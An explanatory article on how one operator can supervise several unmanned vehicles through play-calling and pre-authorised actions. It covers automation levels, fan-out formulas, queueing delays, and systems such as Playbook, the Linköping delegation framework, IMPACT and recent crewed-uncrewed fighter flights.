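# Play-calling and pre-authorised actions in the control of several unmanned vehicles by one operator

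## Why one operator cannot steer several vehicles

Play-calling and pre-authorisation are two ways for one person to direct several unmanned vehicles at once. In play-calling, the operator chooses a prepared team task, called a "play", and fills in details such as the place and time. In pre-authorisation, a person approves an action beforehand, and the vehicles' software may then start it by itself when stated conditions hold. Most knowledge of both methods comes from military aviation and from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines.

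An unmanned vehicle has nobody on board and may be an aircraft, a ground robot, a boat or a submersible. One mission can combine several types. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator controls air, surface and underwater vehicles and must protect an asset against several attackers at once.

In remote piloting, a person steers one vehicle from a distance, watching its camera picture and instruments and working its controls. In supervisory control, the operator instead sets tasks and limits for the automation and watches the result. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of the supervisor's five jobs: planning the course of action, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening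 where necessary and learning from the outcome for next time. The amount of monitoring and intervention needed depends on how well the supervisor planned and instructed.

An operator "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, and so has to look at every one. An operator "on the loop" watches while the software acts and can step in, but this helps only if the operator happens to be looking.

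### Levels of automation

Engineers often place such arrangements on a scale. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Chen and colleagues reproduce a later version with ten levels. Six of them are enough to show the idea, using the example of a drone with a storm across its route.

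| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator notices the storm and plans a new route without help. |
| 3 | The software narrows the routes to a few, and the operator picks one. |
| 5 | The software proposes a route and flies it once the operator approves. |
| 6 | The software announces a route and flies it unless the operator vetoes it in time. |
| 7 | The software changes the route and then informs the operator. |
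| 10 | The software decides everything and ignores the operator. |

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception.

A single number describes a system's automation poorly, because a system can be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, separate four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Their example is THAAD, a US system for shooting down ballistic missiles. It is highly automated in the first three stages but has a low level of automation in the fourth, so that a person keeps control over the execution. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, went further and redefined a level as a pattern of roles and authorisations,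 task by task. The scales are still used, although *Designing by Degree*, a recent conference paper, finds that many of them fit poorly with the decision-making models that designers use to reason about who is responsible for what.

The division of work can also change during a mission. In adaptable automation the operator decides how much to delegate, while in adaptive automation the system decides. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of adaptable automation in which a pilot adjusts the level of automation to suit the phase of flight. An aircraft that takes over tasks when its sensors indicate that the pilot is overloaded is adaptive. An ordinary autopilot is neither, because it does a fixed share of the work from when the pilot switches it on until the pilot switches it off.

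Choosing the level of automation gives the operator one more thing to do, perhaps at the worst moment, but a system that chooses it may surprise the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. Better sensors do not remove the difficulty. Vogl (2026) points out in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* that the same bodily signs can come from workload, stress, fatigue or surprise, and that even a correct reading of the operator's state does not establish that the automation should step in.

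Plays and pre-authorised actions are forms of adaptable automation, since a person decides what to hand over. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* summarises work by Calhoun and colleagues, who built an adaptable interface with four modes of control, from manual flying to plays. The pilots who tried it wanted the further freedom to use several modes within a single task.

### Neglect time and fan-out

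The usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle is based on two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the vehicle back to acceptable performance.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain the first of these with a very simple robot. It accepts a compass direction, drives that way until it meets a tree or a rock, and stops. The user is free until then. If the obstacles stand closer together the robot stops sooner, so neglect time is a property of the robot and its surroundings together. From the two times Olsen and Goodrich calculate the share of the user's time that one robot takes up, which is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Turned upside down, that fraction gives the number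 of robots the user can serve, or the "fan-out":

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. It takes up 20 seconds of every 120, or a sixth of the operator's time, and the formula gives 100/20 + 1 = 6 vehicles. The added 1 is the vehicle the operator is dealing with while the others run by themselves. If better software raises the neglect time to 300 seconds, the result is 300/20 + 1 = 16. Under remote piloting the neglect time is close to zero, so the formula gives one vehicle, however skilled the pilot.

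The formula also shows how far some plans depend on automation. NASA slides list goals for small delivery drones of four aircraft to one operator at first and 400 aircraft to four operators in the long term. If each interaction takes 20 seconds, the first goal requires a neglect time of one minute and the second requires 33 minutes.

One operator can control more vehicles if each can be left alone for longer or takes less time to serve, and the slides connect each of these with a tool. Neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can go on before it needs a person, depends on the automation and on working agreements. These are explicit records of what the operator and the software may each do, and a permission given in advance lengthens neglect time. The time needed to serve a vehicle depends on how contingencies are handled and on the playbook, because calling a play shortens the instruction.

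The two times are not independent, and a long neglect time is not an improvement by itself. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can reason its way through a long task but accepts orders only as statements in formal logic. It would run alone for a long time, but the effort of writing the orders could cancel the gain. They also note that making a robot drive more slowly lengthens its neglect time, which doesn't help if the task is to reach a destination.

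### When several vehicles need help at once

Six vehicles that each work acceptably for 100 seconds and then need 20 seconds of attention fill the operator's time completely, but only if their calls arrive exactly 20 seconds apart. If all six call together, the last one waits 100 seconds. Real calls fall somewhere between these extremes. If both times vary randomly around the same averages, following exponential distributions, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 28 seconds before the operator turns to a vehicle. On average, only four of the six are then working acceptably at any moment, whereas the formula gives five, with the operator attending to the sixth.

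In several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell (2008) in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, operators' performance also fell markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the worked example, that limit alone reduces the number of vehicles one operator can control from six to four.

Cummings and Mitchell proposed to count the waiting. They distinguish the time a vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do about it, which is already part of interaction time, from two other waits: in the queue behind other vehicles, and for an operator who has not noticed that anything is wrong. These last two go below the line:

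vehicles per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A wait of 30 seconds turns the six vehicles of the example into three. (The waiting would itself shrink with a smaller team, so the figure has to come from measurements on a team of about the right size.)

They then measured the waits in an experiment in which twelve people each supervised four simulated attack drones through two half-hour sessions, with one of four kinds of software support. The average wait was 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, when more of the plan had to change. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software support.

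The smallest loss, 36%, came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators using it still overlooked vehicles that needed their attention. The version that did worst highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other settings. The finding that far more time was lost to unnoticed problems than to queues is harder to dismiss, because the gap is so wide.

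Not everyone agrees that the fan-out estimate is too high. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the estimate, and that its size depends on how much the two times vary and on the order in which the operator serves the robots. The queueing calculation above suggests how both views can be true. With six vehicles and irregular calls, the operator is idle for about a fifth of the time, so adding a seventh vehicle raises the average number at work from 4.0 to 4.4. It also raises the average wait from 28 seconds to 39. Whether the seventh vehicle is worth adding depends on how much harm waiting does, which is little for a robot surveying a field but much more for an aircraft heading for a threat.

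A low average workload is weak evidence that one operator can manage a team. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would occupy one shared operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The estimate is based on measurements of single robots learning tasks with objects such as a test tube and a brush; nobody ran ten robots together. The paper notes that these averages set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

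A weakness of neglect time is that it mixes what the robot can do with what the operator believes it can do. Olsen and Goodrich had already seen that users who distrust a robot interrupt it early. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on how many robots a person can handle, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. In the study, this model predicted the number better than the two most common models, which both overestimated it. If that is right, better software will help less than expected unless the operator also knows how long it can run without help.

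### The choice in delegation

To supervise more vehicles, an operator must give fewer approvals or give one approval for many actions. Either way, software makes more of the decisions. Commanding vehicles in groups, as a play does, has a similar drawback. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) reports three experiments in which group commands were necessary for large teams but reduced the operator's ability to observe and direct any single member.

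A decision aid's mistakes can do more harm when the aid is more reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which people used a decision aid to match friendly units to enemy targets. Correct recommendations made their choices faster and more accurate. Wrong ones made accuracy drop sharply, and the drop was worse with an aid that was right 80% of the time than with one that was right 60% of the time, presumably because people had less reason to check it. Information without a recommendation did not cause such a drop. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that gathering and analysing information can be automated to a very high level, but that a person should make the final decision where lives or safety are at stake. They made an exception for certain safety responses, which could start without the crew's permission.

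That advice is easy to follow with one vehicle and hard with sixteen. At a neglect time of 300 seconds, the operator attends to each of the sixteen for 20 seconds in every 320, and the vehicle's software has to handle whatever happens in the other 300.

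## What a play specifies

How well a vehicle performs when nobody is watching it depends on what the operator told its software beforehand. A play is a named, prepared task for one or more vehicles that specifies a goal and an acceptable range of ways to reach it. It is more detailed than an order that names only the result, which leaves the operator guessing what the vehicles will do, but less detailed than an order that spells out every movement, which takes too long to give and soon goes out of date.

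Play-calling comes from team sports. A captain has no time mid-game to tell each player where to run, so the captain calls out the name of a play that the team has practised. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run as far down the field as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name specifies the goal, gaining a lot of ground, and the method, a long pass, but leaves open how many players run, which paths they take, who receives the ball and when the quarterback throws it. Running with the ball would not count as a Hail Mary, even if it gained as much ground, because the play requires a long pass.

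A captain who calls a play by name alone accepts any version of it. With a little more time, the captain can be more specific, for instance by telling four of the players which paths to run. The captain chooses how much effort to put into the order, and gives up some control over the details when there is no time to specify them.

### The Playbook

From 1999 onwards, Christopher Miller of the US company Smart Information Flow Technologies worked with colleagues on applying this idea to unmanned vehicles. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes an early version for combat aircraft. At the time, unmanned aircraft over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers each, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more aircraft in a realistic simulation.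 Miller later set out the theory with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, which argues that people can delegate to software much as they delegate to other people, provided that the person and the software share a model of the tasks.

In Playbook, that model is a tree. The whole mission is at the top and divides into subtasks, which divide again. A ground attack, for example, must include a flight in, an attack on the target and a flight out. It may also include suppressing air defences, for which the tree lists three alternative methods: artillery fire, a decoy or an additional attack. The tree also fixes some of the order. Take-off comes first, and if the aircraft assemble in a group, they do so before flying to the objective.

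Each task has blanks for details such as the place, the aircraft and the start time. The operator chooses among the tasks, fills in some of the blanks and may stop at almost any level of the tree. Only the record of a finished flight is complete in every detail. Miller and colleagues point out that a complete plan would contain entries such as a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a given fraction of a second, which the first gust would make useless.

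The prototype had three plays. To call the one named "Airfield Denial", the operator picks it from the screen and marks four points on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. After these five selections, the operator can press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the software, or specify the aircraft, the formation, height limits or particular waypoints.

A planner, a program that works out sequences of actions, fills the remaining gaps. It picks subtasks and methods until it reaches actions that the vehicles' control software can carry out. It also checks whether the plan can reach the goal with the available aircraft, fuel and time. The check runs while the operator is still choosing, so the screen can grey out options that earlier choices have ruled out. If the operator picks a target beyond the aircraft's range, the planner must report the problem rather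 than silently substitute a nearer target. During the flight, a separate program continually makes small adjustments to the plan.

"Feasible" here means feasible according to the planner's data, so a route past an air-defence battery will pass the check if nobody has added the battery to that data. Miller and colleagues left the operator some choices that a planner could have made, such as which target to select.

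### Five ways to delegate one task

A play call combines several kinds of instruction that a supervisor could also give separately. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes five: a goal, a full or partial plan, prohibitions, requirements, and priorities, which Miller calls a "policy". The table applies them to an operator who wants a drone to photograph a bridge.

| Way of delegating | Example | What the software still decides |
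|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get a clear picture of the bridge by 14:00." | The drone, route, height and camera, and whether to try again if a picture is blurred |
| Plan | "Take off, follow the river to the bridge, photograph it from 200 metres and return." | Details within each step, such as speed |
| Things forbidden | "Do not fly over the town." | Everything else about the task, including the way round the town |
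| Things required | "Use the infrared camera and approach from the north." | Everything else about the task, such as the drone and the height |
| Priorities | "The bridge matters more than the road, and new pictures matter more than old ones." | Which pictures to take, and with which drones, when there are too few drones for all of them |

The difference between a goal and a plan shows when something goes wrong. Suppose low cloud hides the bridge from an aircraft at 200 metres. Software given only the plan photographs the cloud and returns, and it has done what the operator asked, because Miller's rule is to follow a plan regardless of the outcome. Software given the goal has to fly lower, wait for a gap in the cloud or report that it cannot get the picture.

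Prohibitions and requirements are incomplete without a goal or a plan. For example, a drone can obey "Do not fly over the town" by staying on the ground. In a play call, the play's name supplies a goal and a partial plan, and the operator adds requirements by filling in the details.

Under the first four methods in the table, software that cannot comply has to report this. Under a policy, the software has no point at which it fails to comply, because it gets as much value as it can from whatever is possible. A policy is therefore useful in situations that nobody foresaw, but the best available result may be poor without the software reporting it.

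Miller's working example of a policy allocated radio capacity on a battlefield. A commander might give requests for weather information a value of 0.2, but raise it to 0.8 if the request comes from a reconnaissance task, concerns a particular satellite and is meant for a particular division. The software checks the rules from most specific to most general and applies the first match. Superiors have their own rules, which may override or modify the result. In one example, a commander values a request at 0.9, the next superior replaces that with 0.5, and the software averages the 0.5 with the top commander's 0.7 to get 0.6. The same calculation could rank requests for drone images.

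No system offered all five methods. The Playbook prototypes handled plans and requirements, and the radio system handled priorities. An operator could order an airfield-denial mission but could not tell the software to put an airfield out of action by whatever means it found. Miller expected that adding goals would require a slight change to the task model and that adding prohibitions would require a smaller one.

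The five methods describe how much the software may choose, but not whether it needs approval before acting on its choices. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) proposes setting that requirement separately for each subtask. In its example, a surveillance play called "Overfly target", an aircraft gets airborne, flies to the target and photographs it. The software might need approval for the first step, have full freedom over the route and only recommend how to take the photograph. Two operators could therefore call the same play and have very different amounts of work to do.

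### What is not a play

"Overfly target" also shows how a play differs from a list of waypoints, the map positions an aircraft flies through in turn. Flying to a waypoint is the lowest step in this play's tree, and the planner repeats it as often as the route requires. An operator who types in the waypoints has done the planner's work, and the software receives positions without a purpose. If a storm covers the third waypoint, the list doesn't show whether a detour would defeat the purpose of the flight. With the play, the planner can look for another route to the target. It can also use an aircraft already in the air, because Miller allows this as another way to complete the step "get airborne".

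A fixed script can include more than movement, such as switching on a camera or dropping a package, but it runs the same steps every time, and its author has to think of any branches beforehand. Miller describes programming as the extreme form of instruction, in which the programmer must foresee every contingency and possible failure. A play permits combinations nobody has listed, as long as they stay within its limits.

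A bare goal permits any method, so neither the operator nor a human pilot sharing the airspace can tell from the order what the vehicles will do. A policy is even less specific, because it ranks results without naming a task.

Plays differ from scripts and bare goals only by degree. A play with every blank filled in is a script, and one with hardly any limits on method is close to a bare goal. A particular play is best described by what the software can still vary.

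Philosophers at the University at Buffalo and engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have tried to define plays more precisely for the US Army. Kasmier, Merrell and colleagues, in *Ontology of Plays for Autonomous Teaming and Collaboration*, define a play as a plan that prescribes a pattern of intentional acts, specifies the roles those acts fulfil and should reliably reach a goal "in some competitive context". The roles are a substantive addition. In their search-and-rescue play, one vehicle relays radio messages, another searches and a third lifts equipment. The relay vehicle must keep the team in contact and may change its height and radio power to do so. Because the play specifies roles rather than particular aircraft, any team with the right equipment can use it. One play can also contain another, such as a protective formation for the flight into hostile territory.

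The requirement of competition is harder to defend. Kasmier and colleagues use it to separate plays from route plans and cooking recipes, but it would also exclude a search for flood victims, even though they propose disaster relief as a use for their definitions. The latitude a play allows in its method distinguishes it well enough from a recipe or a fixed route, so the definition does not need to require an opponent.

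Even a carefully defined play leaves out much of what keeps it acceptable. A football captain does not tell players not to shoot the other team, because they already know the rules of the game and of society. Miller calls such unstated rules and priorities the "backplane". Unmanned aircraft already have a limited version of it in their built-in defaults, such as flying to a set point when they lose the radio link, or raising an alert when they have only just enough fuel to get home. Miller wants software to check each play against these defaults before the play starts and warn the pilot if, for example, it would use up the fuel reserve. But the operator has to guess what the backplane contains, and may guess wrong.

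### The Linköping account of delegation

A group at Linköping University in Sweden approached the same problem through logic. Doherty and Heintz, in *A Delegation-Based Cooperative Robotic Framework*, write an act of delegation as

Delegate(A, B, task, constraints)

where A hands the task to B. The task consists of a goal and, optionally, a plan for reaching it. The constraints can limit such things as time, place and equipment. If A gives only a goal and few constraints, B has a great deal of freedom. If A gives a sequence of actions and many constraints, B has little. Delegation succeeds only if A wants the goal, depends on B for it and has reason to think that B can do the task, and if B's own check gives the same answer. B is then committed to the task.

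For a vehicle, "can do" comes down to a calculation. The vehicle must have the right equipment and enough fuel or battery power, and there must be at least one way to satisfy all the constraints together. For a simple flight, Doherty and Heintz use

end time = start time + distance / speed

with the speed between the aircraft's minimum and maximum. Take a drone that flies at 10 to 20 metres per second and a bridge 12 kilometres away. Without a deadline, the software may choose any speed in that range, and the flight lasts between 10 and 20 minutes. A limit of 15 minutes rules out every speed below 13.3 metres per second. A limit of 10 minutes leaves only the maximum speed, and a limit of 8 minutes leaves nothing, so the drone cannot accept the task. Tighter constraints mean less autonomy in this exact sense: they remove options. Counting the constraints would be misleading, since a limit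 of 25 minutes is also a constraint and removes none.

Larger tasks form trees, as in Playbook. A tree can order steps in sequence or side by side, repeat them, or choose between them when a condition becomes known. It can also contain a bare goal, which a planner must first expand into actions. The two systems differ mainly in who does the planning. In Playbook, one planner works between the operator and the vehicles, whereas in the Linköping system a vehicle receives the whole tree, keeps what it can do and delegates the rest to others. *Hastily Formed Knowledge Networks and Distributed Situation Awareness for Collaborative Robotics* (Berger, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) explains that each vehicle declares beforehand which actions it offers, and on receiving a request checks its constraints to determine whether it can carry it out. A vehicle may also delegate a task to the operator, which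 Playbook does not provide for.

Doherty and Heintz illustrate the process with five survivors of a disaster who each need a box of supplies. Two unmanned aircraft are available, and only one of them can lift a carrier that holds four boxes. That aircraft receives the mission and auctions each step to the aircraft that can do it at the least extra cost. The resulting schedule takes 58 minutes. The operator adds a 30-minute limit, which makes the schedule invalid. The software then undoes part of the allocation and tries alternatives, which can include an idle aircraft from another operator's mission, until it finds one that meets the limit. The operator inspects and approves the new allocation before any aircraft flies.

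The 30 minutes are best taken as an illustration. When Doherty and Heintz later tested the same task with four aircraft and various time limits, the lowest achievable limit was 53, apparently in minutes. The software exchanged the most messages when no allocation was possible or the limit was only just achievable, so an operator may wait longest for an answer in those cases.

Doherty and Heintz describe their task trees as a compromise between a stored plan and one that a planner makes from scratch. A play is a special case of such a tree, one that somebody has prepared, named and left partly blank. An operator in a hurry needs the name, although it plays no part in the logic. The relief example also confirms that freedom of choice differs from freedom to act, since the aircraft worked out the whole schedule and still needed approval to start.

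### When no play fits

Suppose the drone reaches the bridge and its camera shows that the bridge has collapsed, with people stranded on a pillar. The operator's library has plays for surveillance and cargo delivery, but none for guiding a rescue boat through debris.

By the definition, the surveillance play gives the drone no authority to do anything about the people. The drone may keep taking pictures, or fall back on a default such as returning home. A quarterback who cannot throw the Hail Mary may run with the ball instead, and Miller considers this useful, although it is no longer the play. The quarterback can do this because the whole team shares the aim of gaining ground. Software can improvise like this only if somebody has encoded the wider aims, and Miller concedes that writing a full and consistent set of them is as hard as the old problem of giving machines common sense.

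The operator can also build the task from smaller pieces of the tree, such as "fly to location". This works but takes up the time that plays are supposed to save. The operator can also look for a play with different requirements. Kasmier and colleagues want their definitions to support such a search, so that a team could ask which plays suit its equipment and new objective and, if none does, which additional vehicle would help. Creating a new play on the spot would be better still, but the early Playbook prototype did not yet allow it.

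An operator can give an automated planner a goal instead of choosing a play from a library, but the planner can still combine only the actions and facts it has. If it has no "guide a boat" action, it cannot include that action in a plan, whatever the goal. Cummings, How and colleagues note in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that automated planners find routes and allocate resources faster than people, but can be brittle when something unexpected happens.

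Play libraries were fixed partly because operators could not simply talk to the software. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, wanted operators to be as free to instruct, redirect and override vehicles as they are with trained people, and asked how this could work without machines that understand ordinary language. That obstacle is now smaller. *HECTOR* (2026) describes a system for supervising robot fleets in which the operator gives a new mission by voice, text or template. The software turns the mission into a formal specification with conditions of time and place, divides it into tasks and allocates them.

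An operator of such a system can ask for something that has no name in any library, but nobody will have rehearsed it. The operator and the designers have both seen what a practised play does. With a new sentence, the operator has to find out whether the software's version matches what they meant. *HECTOR* displays the divided tasks and the logical formulas for this purpose, but few people could check a formula while others are waiting on a pillar. A fixed library is therefore still worth having for situations that can be foreseen.

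A play that only appears to fit is more dangerous than having no matching play, because in the latter case the operator at least knows that there is a problem. If the cargo play accepts the pillar as a delivery point, the planner will report a feasible plan. The downdraught from the rotors could still knock somebody into the river, because the designers may not have thought to include a constraint to prevent it.

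### When two plays need the same vehicle

Leaving some choices open in a play helps the planner resolve conflicts between plays. Suppose the surveillance play needs a drone at the bridge from 14:00 to 14:20, and the operator calls a second play that needs a radio relay above a valley from 14:10. If the operator left the choice of drone open, the planner can resolve the conflict by assigning another one.

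If only one drone is suitable for both plays, software can still detect the conflict. The Playbook planner tracks limits within and between plans, and the Linköping system lets one vehicle hold several tasks as long as all their constraints remain consistent. If the flight from the bridge to the valley takes five minutes and the relay can wait until 14:25, the drone can serve both plays. If the relay cannot wait, no schedule can satisfy both, and the plays do not determine which should take priority, because each specifies a goal and the permitted means but not its importance relative to the other.

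The ranking of tasks has to come from outside the plays. A policy can supply it by giving the relay a higher value than the pictures. Miller observes that an ordinary order often implies a policy, since a commander who calls one unit's task the most important also gives that unit first claim on aircraft and fuel. Without a ranking, the operator has to decide.

Miller separates authority over tasks from authority over vehicles because a play may use a drone that belongs to somebody else. Software might use a company's own drone freely but need permission to use the battalion's for the same play. Researchers working on IMPACT, a US Air Force control station built around plays, plan to explore a similar arrangement between operators. One operator could ask to "borrow" another's vehicle for a set time or a particular task (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of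 a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle*).

A play that loses a drone needs a new feasibility check, no matter who gets the drone, because the planner approved the play on the assumption that the drone would be available.

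## From play call to vehicle movement

After a play call, software has to choose the vehicles, plan their routes and show the operator the result before any vehicle moves. IMPACT, a US Air Force research station, does all of this on one operator's screens. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype in which one person directs a dozen simulated air, land and water vehicles defending a military base.

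Suppose a sensor on the base's north fence raises an alarm. The operator wants a ground vehicle to inspect the fence and an aircraft to search the surroundings, in case someone has already got through.

### One call, step by step

The operator selects the icon for a suitable play, marks the alarm's location on the map, and can let the software fill in the remaining details.

A program called an agent then compares the available vehicles and recommends which ones to send. Frost and colleagues name estimated travel time and fuel use among its criteria. These can favour different vehicles. One aircraft might be two and a half minutes from the fence with enough fuel to search for five minutes, while another is five minutes away and could search for an hour.

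Next, a planner computes a route for each vehicle, taking account of restrictions such as no-fly zones. The ground vehicle needs only a way to the fence. The aircraft also needs a search pattern, in this case an expanding square, which is a spiral of straight legs around the place of the alarm. The first two legs are as long as the strip of ground that the camera covers is wide. The next two are twice as long, the two after that three times as long, and so on, so that each turn of the spiral lies just outside the previous one. For a square that is n strips wide, the aircraft flies

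distance = (n² − 1) × width of the strip

If the camera covers a strip 100 metres wide and the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second, it searches a square of 500 metres in 2 minutes and a square of 900 metres in 6 minutes and 40 seconds. An intruder walking at 1.5 metres per second can be 225 metres from the fence after two and a half minutes and 450 metres after five. The nearer aircraft therefore only needs to search the smaller square, and it finishes before the other one arrives. The later aircraft has to search for more than three times as long while the intruder keeps walking. Calling a play slowly has the same effect as sending a more distant aircraft. An operator who drew the larger pattern by hand would have to place 18 waypoints while the search area grew.

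The operator now sees a proposed plan and can accept it or change it first. In the example, the operator might prefer the second aircraft because the first would have only three minutes of fuel left to watch anyone it found. The agent cannot take this into account unless the operator or a designer has specified that watching matters.

Once the operator accepts the plan, the vehicles set off and the play joins a list of active plays, where the operator can cancel it. A separate program monitors the play's progress and alerts the operator if, for instance, a vehicle will not arrive on time.

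### One approval for the whole plan

The operator approves the plan once, and the software does not ask again before each turn of the spiral or each junction on the way to the fence. On the scale of automation levels, the plan as a whole is at level 5, where the software proposes and waits for consent, but the movements within it are at a higher level. Asking only once saves the operator's attention, but it also makes that one approval more important. An operator who accepts 18 waypoints and a ground route with one press has probably looked at the overall shape of the plan and not at every point.

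The approval also rests on information that can go out of date. The monitoring program can detect that a vehicle has fallen behind schedule by comparing its progress with the plan, but it doesn't check whether the reason for the plan still holds. If the guards discover that a deer set off the alarm, the play will continue normally until the operator cancels it.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a civil system for inspecting buildings with drones, lets the operator correct one vehicle without cancelling the whole play. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset that displays a miniature of the site, with the drones moving around it. Before the mission, the operator loads the building's boundaries and the points to inspect. One command starts the inspection, and the drones then work by themselves. The operator can edit a drone's route, steer it by hand using its camera view or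 recall the whole fleet.

The operator can manually control only one drone at a time. Meanwhile, the others continue, and they resolve route conflicts, hold position or return home if there is a serious problem. An early version of the display centred on the selected drone and turned and moved with it. This made taking over quicker, but pilots said they lost sight of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom. Six experienced pilots tested the finished system in simulation. They could supervise five to ten drones while keeping track of the situation, but with more they tended to wait for alerts. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and the test involved stationary buildings rather than moving intruders.

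### The Task Manager

To handle a fence alarm, the operator has to acknowledge it, send vehicles, look at the pictures and report what they show. A play covers only part of this work, so IMPACT separates tasks, which are what the operator has to get done, from the plays that help to do them. A task may need several plays, and some of its steps may need none.

The operator keeps track of tasks in a window called the Task Manager. *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management* (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which mission events arrive as chat messages and an agent turns each one into a task with its own icon. The operator can start work from the icon instead of remembering the message and searching for the right control. The agent can misread a message, so the original text remains available with the task.

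The first design arranged the icons in rows by priority, with the most urgent at the top. A circle around each icon showed who had to do the task. The circle was solid for the operator, dotted for a teammate, and drawn in alternating dashes and dots for both people. Selecting an icon opened a second window with the chat message, the age of the task, its subtasks and their status, and a way to pass a subtask to somebody else.

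Twenty-four people used this version in a study of teams, half of them with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4.38 for general look and feel, 4.46 for how it ordered the tasks and 4.42 for how clearly it showed the next steps. In their comments, they said that the information they needed was there, but that they had to open each task to see how much of that task was complete. They also could not easily see which play belonged to which task, and it took them a long time to work out who was doing what because they had to read the line around every icon.

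These complaints are more informative than the ratings. An operator with eight open tasks may have to open eight windows to find the one that has stalled. Most of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured came from problems operators had not noticed, and a display that shows a task's status only after a click makes such waiting more likely.

In the redesign, Frost and colleagues kept all the functions and moved the important information to the main window. A bar under each icon now has a section for each subtask, and each section darkens when its subtask is complete. For the fence alarm, the operator might see that the vehicles have been sent and the pictures checked but that nobody has written the report. Clicking on a section shows its details without opening another window.

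Each task also has its own colour, which all the plays called for that task share. Previously, colours distinguished one play from another. If the operator adds a play to block the road behind the north fence, it will now have the same colour as the search. This makes it easier to see that both plays belong to the same task, but harder to tell them apart. The change seems sensible because the plays also differ in their icons and locations.

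The redesign replaced the circles with columns. The main window now has one column for the operator's own tasks and one for shared tasks, and the operator can open others for teammates' tasks. Participants had disagreed about whether to display teammates' tasks all the time, but they all wanted to be able to look them up. Columns can also distinguish between several teammates, whereas a dotted circle could only mean "somebody else". When Frost and colleagues published the redesign, they had not yet tested whether it improved operators' performance, but they expected it would and proposed to compare the two versions directly.

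### The same division of work in flight

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat US fighter, directed an uncrewed jet in flight. The jet, Anduril's YFQ-44A, is one of the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly with crewed fighters under a person's direction. The Air Force said the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" and gave "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A" (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The drone's autonomy software worked out how to follow them, and flew manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force calls this "airborne tactical command and in-flight control" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

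As in IMPACT, the pilot decided what the drone should do and the software determined how to fly it. But a "high-level directive" can be anything from a named play to a bare goal, so the term alone does not show how much was left to the YFQ-44A's software.

The flight went further than earlier ones. In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters had flown alongside both types of CCA without controlling them. An F-22 pilot had commanded a drone a year earlier, but it was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet that its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied for the test. That flight took place over a Nevada test range on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

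### The tablet and the reference architecture

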